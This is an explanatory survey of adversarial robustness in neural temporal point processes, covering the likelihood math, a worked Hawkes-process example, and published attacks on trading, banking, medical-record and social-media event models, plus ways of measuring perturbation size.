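# Adversarial robustness of neural temporal point processes

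## Event sequences, the models that predict them, and adversarial examples

A neural temporal point process is a neural network that takes a sequence of past events and outputs a probability distribution over the time and type of the next one. Bosser and Ben Taieb (2023), in *On the Predictive Accuracy of Neural Temporal Point Process Models*, name online shopping, earthquakes, electronic health records and social media activity as typical sources of these sequences. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the forecasts stay accurate when somebody deliberately alters the sequence.

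An event sequence is a list of events in time order. Each event has a timestamp, and the gaps between events are irregular. Most sequences also give each event a mark, which is its type or some other attribute. Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, gives as examples earthquakes marked with their magnitudes and accidents marked with the type of injury. The history at time $t$ is the times and marks of all events before $t$.

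The standard theory assumes that no two events coincide, but real records often contain ties. In the intensive-care data used in *Flexible Intensities Matter* (Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle, 2026), 41.6% of events fall in the same recorded minute as the event before them. Because a continuous-time model gives zero probability to a tie, the three researchers scattered such events at random within their minute. The order of events within a minute is therefore random in the prepared data.

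### From intensity to likelihood

The conditional intensity, written $\lambda^*(t)$, is the expected number of events per unit of time at the moment $t$, given everything that happened before. The asterisk is a reminder that the value depends on the history. Suppose the last event happened at $t_n$, and let $f$ be the probability density of the next event time and $F$ its cumulative distribution. Rasmussen defines

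$$\lambda^*(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)} .$$

The denominator is the probability that no event occurs between $t_n$ and $t$, so the intensity is the event rate at $t$ given that none has occurred since $t_n$.

Going back from the intensity to the density takes three steps. Since $f$ is the derivative of $F$, the right-hand side equals $-\frac{d}{dt}\log(1-F(t))$. Integrating from $t_n$ to $t$, with $F(t_n)=0$, gives $1-F(t) = \exp\left(-\int_{t_n}^{t}\lambda^*(s)\,ds\right)$. Multiplying by the intensity then gives

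$$f(t) = \lambda^*(t)\,\exp\left(-\int_{t_n}^{t}\lambda^*(s)\,ds\right),$$

the rate at $t$ times the chance of having waited that long.

The likelihood of a whole sequence on a window from 0 to $T$ is the product of these densities, one per event, and a last factor for the silence between the final event and $T$. The exponents join into a single integral. Marks add one factor per event, $p^*(k_i \mid t_i)$, the probability of the mark that occurred given its time and the history. Taking logarithms:

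$$\log L = \sum_i \log \lambda^*(t_i) + \sum_i \log p^*(k_i \mid t_i) - \int_0^T \lambda^*(s)\,ds .$$

The first sum rewards high intensity at the times when events occurred, and the second rewards probability placed on the correct event type. The integral penalizes intensity throughout the window, including stretches without events. Without it, a model could increase its score without limit by raising its intensity everywhere. In the simplest case, a Poisson process with constant rate $\lambda$, the unmarked log-likelihood of $n$ events is $n\log\lambda - \lambda T$, which peaks at $\lambda = n/T$, the number of events per unit of time.

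A model trained on this likelihood can make several kinds of forecast. The expected next time is the mean of the density $f$. The most probable mark at a given time is the one with the largest share of the intensity. An attacker may target either forecast, and a history that makes one much less accurate may have little effect on the other.

### A Hawkes process with one event moved

In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the intensity, so events cluster. Consider an example with a base rate of 0.2, where each past event adds $0.8\exp(-\text{elapsed time})$ to the intensity. Over all later time, each event directly triggers 0.8 further events on average, a figure called the branching ratio. Events happened at times 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5, and the forecast is due at time 3.

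The three events now contribute 0.108, 0.294 and 0.485. Adding the base rate gives an intensity of about 1.09 at time 3. Changing the last timestamp from 2.5 to 2.9 raises that event's contribution to 0.724 and the intensity to about 1.33, a 22% increase. The table compares this change with two others of the same size.

| History | Intensity at time 3 | Chance of an event between 3 and 4 | Log-likelihood of the history up to 3 |
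|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 (true) | 1.09 | 53% | −4.57 |
| 1.0, 2.0, 2.9 | 1.33 | 60% | −4.63 |
| 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.93 | 48% | −4.41 |
| 1.4, 2.0, 2.5 | 1.14 | 55% | −4.17 |

Moving the oldest event later by 0.4 raises the intensity by only 0.05, less than a quarter of the 0.24 increase from moving the newest event by the same amount. Recent timestamps therefore affect the intensity more, at least with a kernel that decays this quickly. The direction of the shift also matters, because the exponential is steeper close to the event. Moving the newest event earlier by 0.4 lowers the intensity by only 0.16.

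The last column is more surprising, because two of the altered histories are more probable under the model than the true one, and the third is only slightly less probable. An event at 2.1 comes right after the event at 2.0, when this process already has a high rate. So a false history can shift the forecast without being much less probable under the model than the true history.

### Neural networks in place of the formula

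The basic Hawkes formula is rigid because events can only excite later events, never inhibit them, and their effects add up. Neural models replace the formula with a learned summary of the history. Bosser and Ben Taieb divide these models into three parts: an event encoder turns each time and mark into a vector, a history encoder condenses those vectors into one summary $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ and the elapsed time into an intensity, a density or a cumulative intensity. Training sets all the weights by maximising the log-likelihood above.

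The first models used recurrent networks, which read events one at a time and update $h$ after each. For the Recurrent Marked Temporal Point Process that Du and colleagues published in 2016, Bosser and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Preventing Conflicting Gradients in Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes*, write the intensity as

$$\lambda^*(t) = \exp\left(w_t\,(t - t_n) + w_h^{\top} h + b\right),$$

where $w_t$, $w_h$ and $b$ are learned. Between events the rate follows a single exponential curve, and the original model treats the next mark as independent of the next time once the history is known.

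*The Neural Hawkes Process* (Mei and Eisner, 2016) lets the summary change between events. Its continuous-time version of an LSTM (a common recurrent network with memory cells) gives each event type its own intensity, which past events can raise or lower. As *Survey on Modeling Intensity Function of Hawkes Process Using Neural Models* (2021) explains, each memory cell decays exponentially towards a resting value after an event, while the earlier recurrent model receives the gaps between events only as numerical inputs. The survey also points out that the earlier model passes its summary through an exponential, so the hidden units act multiplicatively. Mei and Eisner instead use the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, which is nearly a straight line for large $x$, so effects are closer to additive. This difference bears on robustness because the same disturbance of $h$ multiplies the earlier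 model's intensity by a factor but, where the softplus is nearly straight, adds a fixed amount to Mei and Eisner's.

The likelihood contains an integral of the intensity. This integral has an exact formula for the single exponential curve of the 2016 model, but not for Mei and Eisner's softplus intensity, so training has to approximate it numerically. Omi, Ueda and Aihara (2019), in *Fully Neural Network based Model for General Temporal Point Processes*, avoided the approximation by having the network output the integral. A recurrent network summarises the history as $h$, and a second network takes $h$ and the elapsed time and returns the cumulative intensity. Differentiating that output with respect to the elapsed time gives the exact intensity. A cumulative intensity must never fall, and *HyperHawkes* (2022), which builds on the model, describes how positive weights and positive activation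 functions guarantee this. It must also be zero at the last event, and grow without limit if another event is certain to come. *Cumulative Hazard Function Based Efficient Multivariate Temporal Point Process Learning* (2024) notes that the 2019 model meets the first of these conditions but not all of the others.

Attention-based models came next. *Self-Attentive Hawkes Processes* (2019) claims to be the first work to link self-attention, the mechanism behind large language models, to Hawkes processes. Zuo and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Hawkes Process*, built a full Transformer for events. Here the summary is a weighted sum over all past events, with weights that depend on how well each past event's vector matches the current one. The model can give a large weight to an event however old it is, whereas a recurrent network has to carry old information through every later update. An old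 event is therefore not automatically harmless, although it was in the Hawkes example. Computation grows with the square of the sequence length, compared with linear growth for a recurrent network.

In 2023, Bosser and Ben Taieb compared neural models on 15 real datasets and found that models using only the most recent events were often about as accurate as those using the whole history. If that is typical, editing recent events has an advantage over editing older ones for many networks, as it does for the Hawkes formula.

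The event encoder deserves more attention than it usually gets, since every edited timestamp passes through it. Some models encode the raw gap between events, others use the logarithm of the gap, and others use a set of sines and cosines of the arrival time. With gaps, moving one event changes both the gap before it and the gap after it. With logarithms, cutting a gap from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the input as much as cutting one from 10 to 1. An edit of a few seconds can therefore change the input very little or a great deal, depending on the encoder and on how close together the events were.

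Time and mark forecasts usually share most of a network's weights. In a 2024 paper, Bosser and Ben Taieb compared the directions in which the time and mark parts of the likelihood would move those weights during training. On MOOC, one of their two preliminary datasets, the directions conflicted in 82% of the recorded updates for the Transformer Hawkes Process and in 87% for the self-attentive model. These frequent conflicts are a good reason to report time errors and mark errors separately when testing an attack.

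### Where the models stand in 2026

Neural models no longer have the clear lead over classical ones that their first papers reported. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that the widely used EasyTPP benchmark compared neural models with a Hawkes process that had a constant base rate, fixed decay rates and no inhibition. Once they gave the Hawkes process flexible curves for its base rate and kernels, it matched or came close to the best neural models on four of five standard datasets. The exception was Amazon reviews, where it trailed by 0.77 nats per event (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms). On the intensive-care data, the best neural model kept a lead of 0.45 nats, concentrated on events within the same minute.

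Greater flexibility mostly sharpened forecasts of when events occur and hardly improved forecasts of their type. Some of the sharpness was spurious. Retweet times lie on a grid, and a flexible density can place narrow spikes on the grid points and raise its likelihood almost without limit. When Mehrtens and colleagues instead scored the probability of the recorded time bin, the gain from extra flexibility disappeared on that dataset. A density with such spikes should also be very sensitive to timestamps that move off the grid, though their experiments did not include altered data.

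Newer designs no longer generate events one at a time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Latent Block-Diffusion Temporal Point Processes* that models which do so accumulate errors over a long forecast, because they build on their own early mistakes. Diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it into data, produce many events at once but typically require the number of events in advance. Their model generates events in successive blocks, using diffusion inside each block. A falsified history is another source of early mistakes, so how a model generates events will matter to anyone who attacks a forecast of twenty events instead of one.

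Pretrained models are also new. Berghaus, Seifner and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models*, trained a single 16-million-parameter Transformer on 14.4 million synthetic events from 72,000 simulated processes. Given an event history and up to 2,000 example sequences from the same system, the model infers the intensity without further training. Results without fine-tuning are mixed. On the Taobao shopping data, it predicted 52% of next marks correctly, against 48% for the best specialised model. On the New York taxi data, it got 47% against about 91%, because pick-ups and drop-offs nearly always alternate there and the synthetic processes contained no such rule. Fine-tuning raised this to 91%. These comparisons are rough because the figures for the specialised models come from an earlier paper whose released code, according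 to Berghaus and colleagues, scores only the last event of each sequence, while they scored all events.

### Adversarial examples and the kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The alteration, called a perturbation, can move, reorder, relabel, add or remove events in a sequence. The main difficulty is defining "slightly", since there are many ways to measure a change to a sequence, and a large enough change ruins any forecast.

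In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients. Training uses gradients to calculate how the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss would change if an input changed slightly, and moves the inputs in the direction that increases the loss. In the Hawkes example, the slope of the intensity at time 3 with respect to each timestamp is 0.108 for the oldest event, 0.294 for the middle one and 0.485 for the newest, so the attacker delays the newest. Based on this slope, a delay of 0.4 should raise the intensity by 0.19. The actual rise is 0.24 because the slope changes along the way, so practical attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. Marks are categories and have no such slope, so attacks on them need another method.

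A black-box attacker has no access to the model's parameters or gradients. If the attacker can query the model, they can submit slightly different histories and estimate the gradients from the outputs. Otherwise, they can compute a perturbation on a different model and try it on the target. If it also works there, the attack is said to transfer.

Whether a perturbation transfers depends on what the two models have in common. Delaying the last event raises the intensity at time 3 in every Hawkes process whose kernels are positive and decay over time. The same attack fails on the self-correcting process, which Rasmussen gives as a model for evenly spaced events. Its intensity is $\exp(\mu t - \alpha N)$, where $N$ is the number of events so far, so moving an event within the past doesn't change it. Neural models lie between these cases. Two networks trained on the same data will probably learn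 a similar dependence on the past, but this isn't guaranteed.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. A test-time attack changes the history that a trained model uses to make a forecast. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the damage ends when the true history is restored. Poisoning changes the training data, and the damage lasts until the model is retrained on clean data. A constant-rate Poisson process is vulnerable only to poisoning. Its forecasts ignore the history, so test-time attacks cannot change them. Its fitted rate is $n/T$, so moving training events within the window has no effect, but adding ten fake events to a window of length 100 raises the rate by 0.1. A model is vulnerable to test-time attacks only to the extent that its forecasts depend on the history, and that dependence is also the reason to prefer it to a constant rate.

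This distinction is less clear for pretrained in-context models, which receive example sequences when they forecast. These examples serve as training data, so someone who can alter them can change the inferred process as a poisoner would, even though no training takes place.

An attacker's practical options depend on who has access to the records, which varies greatly between an exchange, a hospital and a social network.

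### Two neighbouring uses of the words

In some work on point processes, "adversarial" describes a training method that involves no attacker editing a history to mislead a finished model. *Recent Advance in Temporal Point Process*, by Yan, reviews this method as an alternative to maximum likelihood. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into artificial data while a second network, the critic, learns to score real and artificial data differently. For event sequences, the noise is itself a sequence drawn from a Poisson process. The gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated sequences estimates a distance between the two distributions, and training adjusts the generator's weights to shrink it. The critic is used only during training. Yan describes the distance as less sensitive to noise and outliers than the likelihood, but that claim is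 about fitting a distribution. This "adversarial learning" differs from adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed sequences chosen to be as harmful to it as possible.

The other source of confusion is the event camera, which does not record frames. Each pixel reports a change in brightness when it occurs, so the output is a stream of events, each with two coordinates, a timestamp and a polarity for brighter or darker. *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a white-box attack on networks that recognise objects from such streams. The attack shifts the coordinates and timestamps of existing events without changing their polarities, and has a reported success rate of 100%. In one example, the network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 4.

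This attack does target event data, and it changes timestamps by following gradients, as in the Hawkes example. But the network it attacks assigns a class label to a complete stream, so the attack either flips the label or fails. A point process outputs a distribution over a future event, which can be wrong by degrees. Camera events also have neighbours in space, and the method of Ren and colleagues spreads each perturbation over nearby events to keep the stream locally consistent. A list of trades or diagnoses has no pixel grid. The success rate on cameras is therefore poor evidence of how easily an attacker could mislead a forecast of the next trade.

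## What an attacker can change in financial, medical and social media records

A trader who wants to mislead a forecast of the next trade can send orders, choose when to send them and cancel any that nobody has filled. But the exchange timestamps every message with its own clock, and the trader cannot edit its records. Bank clients and social media users are in much the same position. They control which events their actions add to the record, but have little power over events already there. Changing the time of a past event requires access to the record itself, which a hospital employee or an intruder on a data feed may have.

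Adding an event can be a stronger attack than delaying one. In the Hawkes example, delaying the newest event by 0.4 raises the intensity at time 3 by 22%. Adding a fourth event at 2.9 raises it by 67%, and raises the chance of an event between times 3 and 4 from 53% to 70%. Deleting the newest event lowers the intensity by 45%.

The table gives the usual position in each field, though details differ between institutions.

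| Attacker and record | Adding events | Changing times | Relabelling or deleting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader, exchange orders | Any order the trader can fund | Only by sending earlier or later | Can cancel an unfilled order, which adds a cancellation to the record | Capital, unwanted trades, prosecution |
| Client, bank transactions | Any purchase | Only by paying earlier or later | Can choose the type of shop; a refund adds an event | The price of the purchase |
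| Employee, hospital record | Codes and results | Can backdate an entry or make it late | Can correct or remove entries, usually leaving a log | Dismissal, prosecution |
| User, social platform | Posts from every account the user controls | Only by posting earlier or later | Can post from another account or delete a post | Little per post; loss of the account |

### Fake orders on an exchange

An order book lists the open offers to buy and sell an asset, with the number of shares at each price. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) measured how cheaply extra orders could mislead a price forecast. They used Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Their models predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The only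 input was the average price in the book, weighted by shares and sampled every 0.01 seconds for 60 seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The simulated attacker adds whole shares at the ten best buying and selling prices. Each order stays in the book until a trade occurs at its price, when the simulation counts it as filled. The attacker uses the gradient of the model's loss to choose orders and may commit up to $100,000. On Ford stock, the attack cut the accuracy of a plain feed-forward network from 36.6% to 7.2%, with an average of about $24,000 in orders, or 0.4% of the shares on the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. The attacker lost less than a dollar on average before fees, because trades are rare within a minute and prices rise about as often as they fall.

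Nvidia was much harder to attack, and no model lost more than 8.1 points. Its shares traded less than Ford's and cost around $180 each, compared with about $9, so adding even one share was a coarse adjustment.

Goldblum and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic because the attacker knows the correct answer, sees the whole minute before placing the first order, and has the model's parameters. They therefore also computed fixed schedules of orders on past data and replayed them on unseen minutes to push the forecast towards a chosen direction. They tested a schedule computed on the feed-forward network against an LSTM the attacker had not seen, with orders equal to 0.8% of the book. It changed the forecast to the attacker's choice in 40% of the cases where the LSTM had been right and the correct answer was not already that choice. Since the LSTM was right only 36% of the time, at most 15%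 of all its forecasts went from correct to the attacker's choice.

The orders were added to a recording of the market, so other traders could not respond to them. In a live market, traders might fill the orders or trade against them, and the attack could cost far more than a dollar. An attacker would also face a legal risk, because the computed attacks resembled spoofing, although no one had programmed them to. Spoofing is placing orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it illegal in the United States.

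The attacked classifiers took input on a regular time grid, so individual events had no timestamps. A point process trained on order messages would receive each fake order and each cancellation as a new event. The fake orders would therefore also change the number of events and the gaps between them, which the weighted average price leaves out. It is unclear how well the attack would work on such a model.

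An attacker could also interfere with the market data on its way to the victim. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes an attacker who manipulates a trading bot's data stream, and tests one reusable perturbation against three prediction models, with and without access to their parameters. The attacker would have to break into a system but would not need trading capital, and could also change the timestamps set by the exchange.

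### Extra purchases in a bank record

A bank client can try to raise their credit score by making a few purchases. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tests this kind of manipulation on classifiers that predict a client's age band, or whether the client will leave the bank or default on a loan. Each transaction has a timestamp, an amount and a merchant category, such as drugstore or cash machine. None of the attacks alters a timestamp. Some replace past transactions, which a client cannot do, and others add transactions to the end of the sequence.

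The attacker has no access to the target model, so it trains a substitute. The target was trained on 65% of each dataset and the substitute on the other 35%. This split favors the attacker, since few outsiders hold a third of a bank's records.

Fursov and colleagues write that changing two transactions or fewer, on average, fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. Their results support this on one of four datasets. Two added purchases changed at most 55% of predictions on the first age dataset and 45% on client departures. On loan defaults, six added purchases changed 27% or 56%, depending on the method. On the second age dataset, the best figure is 88% when calculated from the share of unchanged predictions (0.12), but 78% when calculated from a second measure, successes divided by the number of edits (0.39 with two edits). All these rates count any changed prediction as a success,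 even one that corrects a client's age band.

The attack may be cheap. In a separate test on the first age dataset, a single added purchase changed 91% of predictions when the amount was capped at 300. With higher caps, up to 100,000, the rate ranged from 80% to 99%. Fursov and colleagues conclude that the amount makes no difference, although the three lowest rates came from the three lowest caps. The single-purchase test probably assumes that the attacker has access to the model, because in their main experiment the same method without access changed only 53% of predictions on this dataset, even with four purchases. With access, it changed all of them.

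Knowing the target's network type helped the attacker on some datasets. When the substitute and the target were both GRUs (a kind of recurrent network), adding two purchases with one of the simpler methods changed 75% of predictions on the second age dataset. The rate fell to 18% with a convolutional substitute and an LSTM target. On the first age dataset, the same switch raised the rate from 51% to 60%. Fursov and colleagues report a marked deterioration across different architectures, but it is clear in only two of their four datasets.

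*Designing an attack-defense game* (2023) later used a competition to make financial transaction models of this kind more robust.

### Altered patient records

Patients decide when to seek care and what to tell a doctor, but staff and machines write the record. The likely attacker is therefore an employee or someone who has broken into the system. *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* (2024) lists ransom, insurance fraud and the manipulation of clinical trials as motives. Wang (2022), in *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples*, notes that healthcare staff can easily spot a large change in a patient's vital signs, so an attacker has to keep changes small to avoid detection.

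Times are easier to falsify in medical records than in financial or social media records. A nurse may measure blood pressure at 13:10 and enter it at 14:00, and a dataset may contain either time. If an attacker shifts a time by a similar amount, the change looks like an ordinary late entry, one of many accidental errors in medical records.

Even so, the published attacks change values and codes and leave the times alone. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an LSTM that predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Their purpose was to find the measurements where an error would do most damage, so that staff could take more care over them. Each patient's record was a grid of 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hourly steps. With $X$ as the true grid, $\tilde X$ as the altered one,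 and $Z_y$ and $Z_{y'}$ as the model's scores for its current label and the opposite one, the attack minimises

$$\max\left(Z_y(\tilde X) - Z_{y'}(\tilde X),\, 0\right) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |\tilde X_{ij} - X_{ij}| .$$

In this white-box attack, the first term reaches zero once the opposite label's score matches the original label's. The second term adds up the sizes of all the changes, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves more entries unchanged.

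Sun and colleagues could change more than half of the model's correct predictions of survival to predictions of death by altering 3% of the entries in a patient's record, about 27 of 912. They changed no entry by more than 15% of its variable's range. Changing a prediction of death to survival was harder. That error might lead to a very sick patient getting less attention.

Those 27 entries do not match 27 lines in a hospital's database, because Sun and colleagues aligned the data by the hour and filled missing values with the patient's average. The attack can therefore change a laboratory value for an hour in which nobody took a sample. An employee editing the real record could not make all of these changes separately, and changing one real result would also shift the filled-in values derived from it.

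The experiment gives some evidence that timing matters. Most changes fell in the last few hours, in line with the greater influence of recent events in the Hawkes example. For two sample patients, overstating sodium some hours before the prediction pushed the model towards predicting survival, while overstating it in the final hour pushed the model towards predicting death. Moving a genuine high reading by a few hours might therefore have a similar effect to falsifying one, though Sun and colleagues did not test this.

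Later attacks dropped the need for gradients and worked on diagnosis and treatment codes. *MedAttacker* (2021) is a black-box attack on models that predict health risks from a sequence of patient visits. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, came closer to point processes by attacking survival models, which estimate how long a patient will go without a given event. The predicted duration is

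$$\hat T = \int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt ,$$

where $S(t)$ is the probability that the event has not happened by time $t$. This is the same quantity as $1 - F(t)$ in the definition of the conditional intensity. But a survival model forecasts one specified event from a patient's covariates, not the next event in a continuing sequence.

For many patients the event never occurs during the study, so the data give only a minimum time to the event. Researchers therefore judge these models largely on whether they rank patients correctly, and *SurvAttack* tries to change that ranking. For each code in each visit, it considers removing the code, replacing it or adding a related one. It scores each option by how much it changes the predicted duration and how similar the record stays, then applies the best options in turn until the ranking flips or the record has changed too much. New codes must belong to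 the same branch of the medical classification as the original and must often occur alongside it. The second condition rules out swapping type 1 diabetes for type 2, because the two almost never appear together in a record.

The attacker needs only the model's outputs, and a successful attack could put a less urgent patient ahead of a critical one for intensive care. Even when the model predicts a time, the attack changes the codes, which correspond to the marks in a point process, and leaves the order of the visits unchanged.

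### Posts and coordinated accounts

Social media users can post whenever they like, and operators of fake accounts can decide which account posts. *PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) studies a malicious user who writes one more post to evade a detector. The attack adds a post because many platforms do not allow edits, and Twitter did not at the time. The generator writes text that suits the topic, imitates the user's style and pushes the detector towards the wrong label. An attacker without access to the detector uses a surrogate trained to copy its predictions.

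He and colleagues attacked two classifiers that detect malicious users, using data on Yelp reviewers and Wikipedia editors. One was TIES, a model used at Facebook, but they tested only its temporal component because their data didn't include connections between users. On Yelp, the extra post lowered the detector's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.69 to 0.50 and reversed 36% of its correct decisions. When the attacker had no access to the detector, the attack reversed 20%.

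Two details make these figures less alarming. Repeating one of the user's old posts on a similar topic reversed 11.5% of correct decisions on Yelp and 16% on Wikipedia, where the full attack reversed 24%, so part of the effect comes from adding any post at all. The rates also include harmless users whom the attack made look malicious, which doesn't help anyone evade detection, and about half of the Yelp users were harmless. The generator controls only the wording of posts, so the attack did not manipulate their timing.

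*Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural temporal point process to detect coordinated accounts. The model's only inputs are which account acted and when, so the accounts are the marks. An attention mechanism estimates how strongly each past action influences the next, and a second component sorts the accounts into groups. Coordinated accounts should appear as a small group that differs from the rest.

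Sharma and colleagues tested the detector on 312 accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency and 1,713 ordinary accounts that discussed the 2016 US election. Without labelled examples, it found 56% of the agency's accounts, and 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the agency. Its average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was 0.80, compared with 0.34 for a Hawkes process. With labelled examples, the detector scored 0.84 and the Hawkes process 0.76. *VigDet* (2021) later added logical rules about timing to this kind of detector to encode prior knowledge about coordination.

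The 2020 experiments tested these defences on accounts that had not adapted to the model. But the operators of such a campaign control everything the detector uses. They can delay a reply, or send it from a different account, which changes the mark. Sharma and colleagues found that influence between coordinated accounts was the strongest but also faded fastest. Spacing out the replies should therefore weaken the signal, though it would also slow amplification. Some operators may already do this, since in one pair of examples from accounts that Twitter suspended, coordinated posts were under six hours apart in one case and more than half a week apart in the other.

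Evading the detector would also poison its training data, because it learns its groups from the same activity that it evaluates. An evader who knew the detector's current weights could not assume that they would stay the same once it trained on the altered posts.

### How practical the attacks are

Traders have manipulated real event records by placing spoof orders, and the Internet Research Agency did so through its social media accounts. But the experiments above all used stored data, and none of them is a documented attack on a neural point process in use. The nearest case is the offline test of one component of Facebook's TIES, which is a classifier, not a point process. In *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025) attack a point process by changing both the times and the order of events. They warn that deployed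 systems may be vulnerable, but the harms they mention, such as a spoiled marketing campaign or a misdirected epidemic policy, are hypothetical.

An attack that can shift any timestamp requires the ability to rewrite stored records, which a hospital employee or an intruder on a data feed might have. A trader or bank client would have to achieve a similar effect by only adding new events.

Traders, clients and ordinary users would also have to commit to each order or post before knowing what others will do, whereas an attack on a stored history can change an early event after seeing every later one. Goldblum and colleagues addressed this problem with fixed schedules, which worked less often than attacks fitted to a known minute. Success rates from attacks on complete histories are therefore better read as upper limits for such attackers, at least when they can make the same kinds of change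 in both settings.

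## How to measure a small change and a large error

An attack matters only if a small change to the history causes a large error in the forecast, so both "small" and "large" need definitions. For images, "small" often means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. This definition works because an image is a fixed grid, so each altered pixel has one original to compare it with, and because all pixels share the same brightness scale.

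Khorshidi, Wang and Mohler (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Temporal Point Process*, applied this kind of limit to event sequences. With $x$ as the true input and $x_{\text{adv}}$ as the altered one, they require

$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The value of $p$ determines how the individual changes combine: $p = 1$ adds up their sizes, $p = 2$ gives the Euclidean length, and $p = \infty$ takes the largest. The paper sets $\epsilon$ to 0.1 in all its attacks.

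Event sequences have no fixed grid. If an attacker adds an event, the original and altered sequences differ in length, so we can't measure the change by subtracting one from the other. Time scales also differ between datasets. In the data used by Chakraborty and colleagues, the average time error without an attack is 0.973 on Taobao and 0.005 on a dataset of electricity use. A shift of 0.1 is therefore about a tenth of the normal error on the first and twenty times that on the second.

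The same edit also has different sizes when measured in timestamps and in gaps. Suppose events occur at times 1, 2, 4 and 7. Delaying the second event by 0.5 lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it, so the total change is 0.5 in timestamps and 1.0 in gaps. Lengthening the first gap by 0.5 while keeping the other gaps fixed moves the last three events, so the total change is 1.5 in timestamps and 0.5 in gaps.

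Over a long sequence, limiting the change to each gap is very different from limiting the change to each timestamp. If each gap may grow by 0.1, the hundredth gap can end 10 units late. If each timestamp may move by 0.1, no event moves further than that, but any two events less than 0.2 apart can change places. Khorshidi and colleagues attacked networks that take gaps as input, but their formula refers only to $x$, so it does not determine how far an event may move in time.

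### Matching events in order

*Wasserstein Learning of Deep Generative Point Process Models* (Xiao, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2017) uses a distance between sequences to train a generative adversarial network on them. Each event in the shorter sequence is paired with one in the longer, and the time differences are added up. Each leftover event adds the time between it and the end of the window, $T$. The distance is the smallest total over all possible pairings.

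Checking every pairing would take far too long, but on a time line there is no need. If two pairs cross, uncrossing them never increases the total, so the cheapest pairing matches first with first, second with second, and so on. For sorted times $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$, with $n \le m$, this gives

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |t_i - \tau_i| + \sum_{i=n+1}^{m} (T - \tau_i) .$$

Each sequence can be drawn as a staircase that rises by one at every event. Then $d$ is the area between the two staircases, as Xiao and colleagues show and *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026) proves again.

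An extra event at time $s$ raises one staircase by a step from $s$ until $T$, so it counts as a change of size $T - s$, which is large for early additions and almost zero for late ones. Mei, Qin and Eisner (2019), in *Imputing Missing Events in Continuous-Time Event Streams*, call this dependence on timing "peculiar", and it makes the measure a poor limit on attacks. In the earlier Hawkes example, with a window ending at time 3, the fake event at 2.9 is a change of size 0.1. Delaying the newest event by 0.4 is a change four times as large but has only about a third of the effect on the intensity. A limit of 0.1 would therefore allow the stronger attack and rule out the weaker one.

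### The distance in the 2025 paper

Xiao and colleagues measured times only and left marks to future work. Chakraborty and colleagues start from their distance, add a mark penalty, and measure time from each sequence's first event. Let $(t_i, c_i)$ be the times and marks of the true sequence and $(t'_i, c'_i)$ those of the altered one, both sorted by time. Then

$$\text{Dist} = \sum_i \Big[\, \big|(t'_i - t'_1) - (t_i - t_1)\big| + \rho_c \,\mathbb{I}[c'_i \ne c_i] \,\Big] ,$$

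where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the marks at position $i$ differ and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_c$ is the price of one mismatch. (The published formula has an extra reordering index on $c'$. Taken literally, it would make the mark penalty for swapping two neighbours zero, which contradicts the paper's own example, so the position-by-position version above is presumably what they meant.)

Suppose the events at times 1, 2, 4 and 7 have marks a, b, a and c. Measured from the first event, the times are 0, 1, 3 and 6. Shifting every event by 5 gives times 6, 7, 9 and 12, which are still 0, 1, 3 and 6 from the first event. The marks also stay in the same order, so the distance between the two sequences is 0.

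If only the second event moves, from 2 to 4.5, it passes the event at 4, and the sorted sequence becomes a at 1, a at 4, b at 4.5 and c at 7. The times from the first event are 0, 3, 3.5 and 6. The second position differs by 2 and the third by 0.5, so the time part is 2.5, which equals the distance the event moved. The marks change from a, b, a, c to a, a, b, c, so two positions differ and the total is $2.5 + 2\rho_c$.

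Chakraborty and colleagues use a pair of examples like these to argue that the amount of noise doesn't control the distance. They attribute this to sorting, but the cause seems narrower. If the second event moves by 1.9, it stops just short of its neighbour and the distance is 1.9. If it moves by 2.1, it passes its neighbour and the distance is $2.1 + 2\rho_c$. The time part grows smoothly through the crossing, because moving one event by some amount always opens an area of that size in the staircase picture. The jump comes entirely from the marks and would disappear if the two neighbours had the same mark. The zero in the first example comes from subtracting the first event's time, not from sorting, since a uniform shift doesn't change the order.

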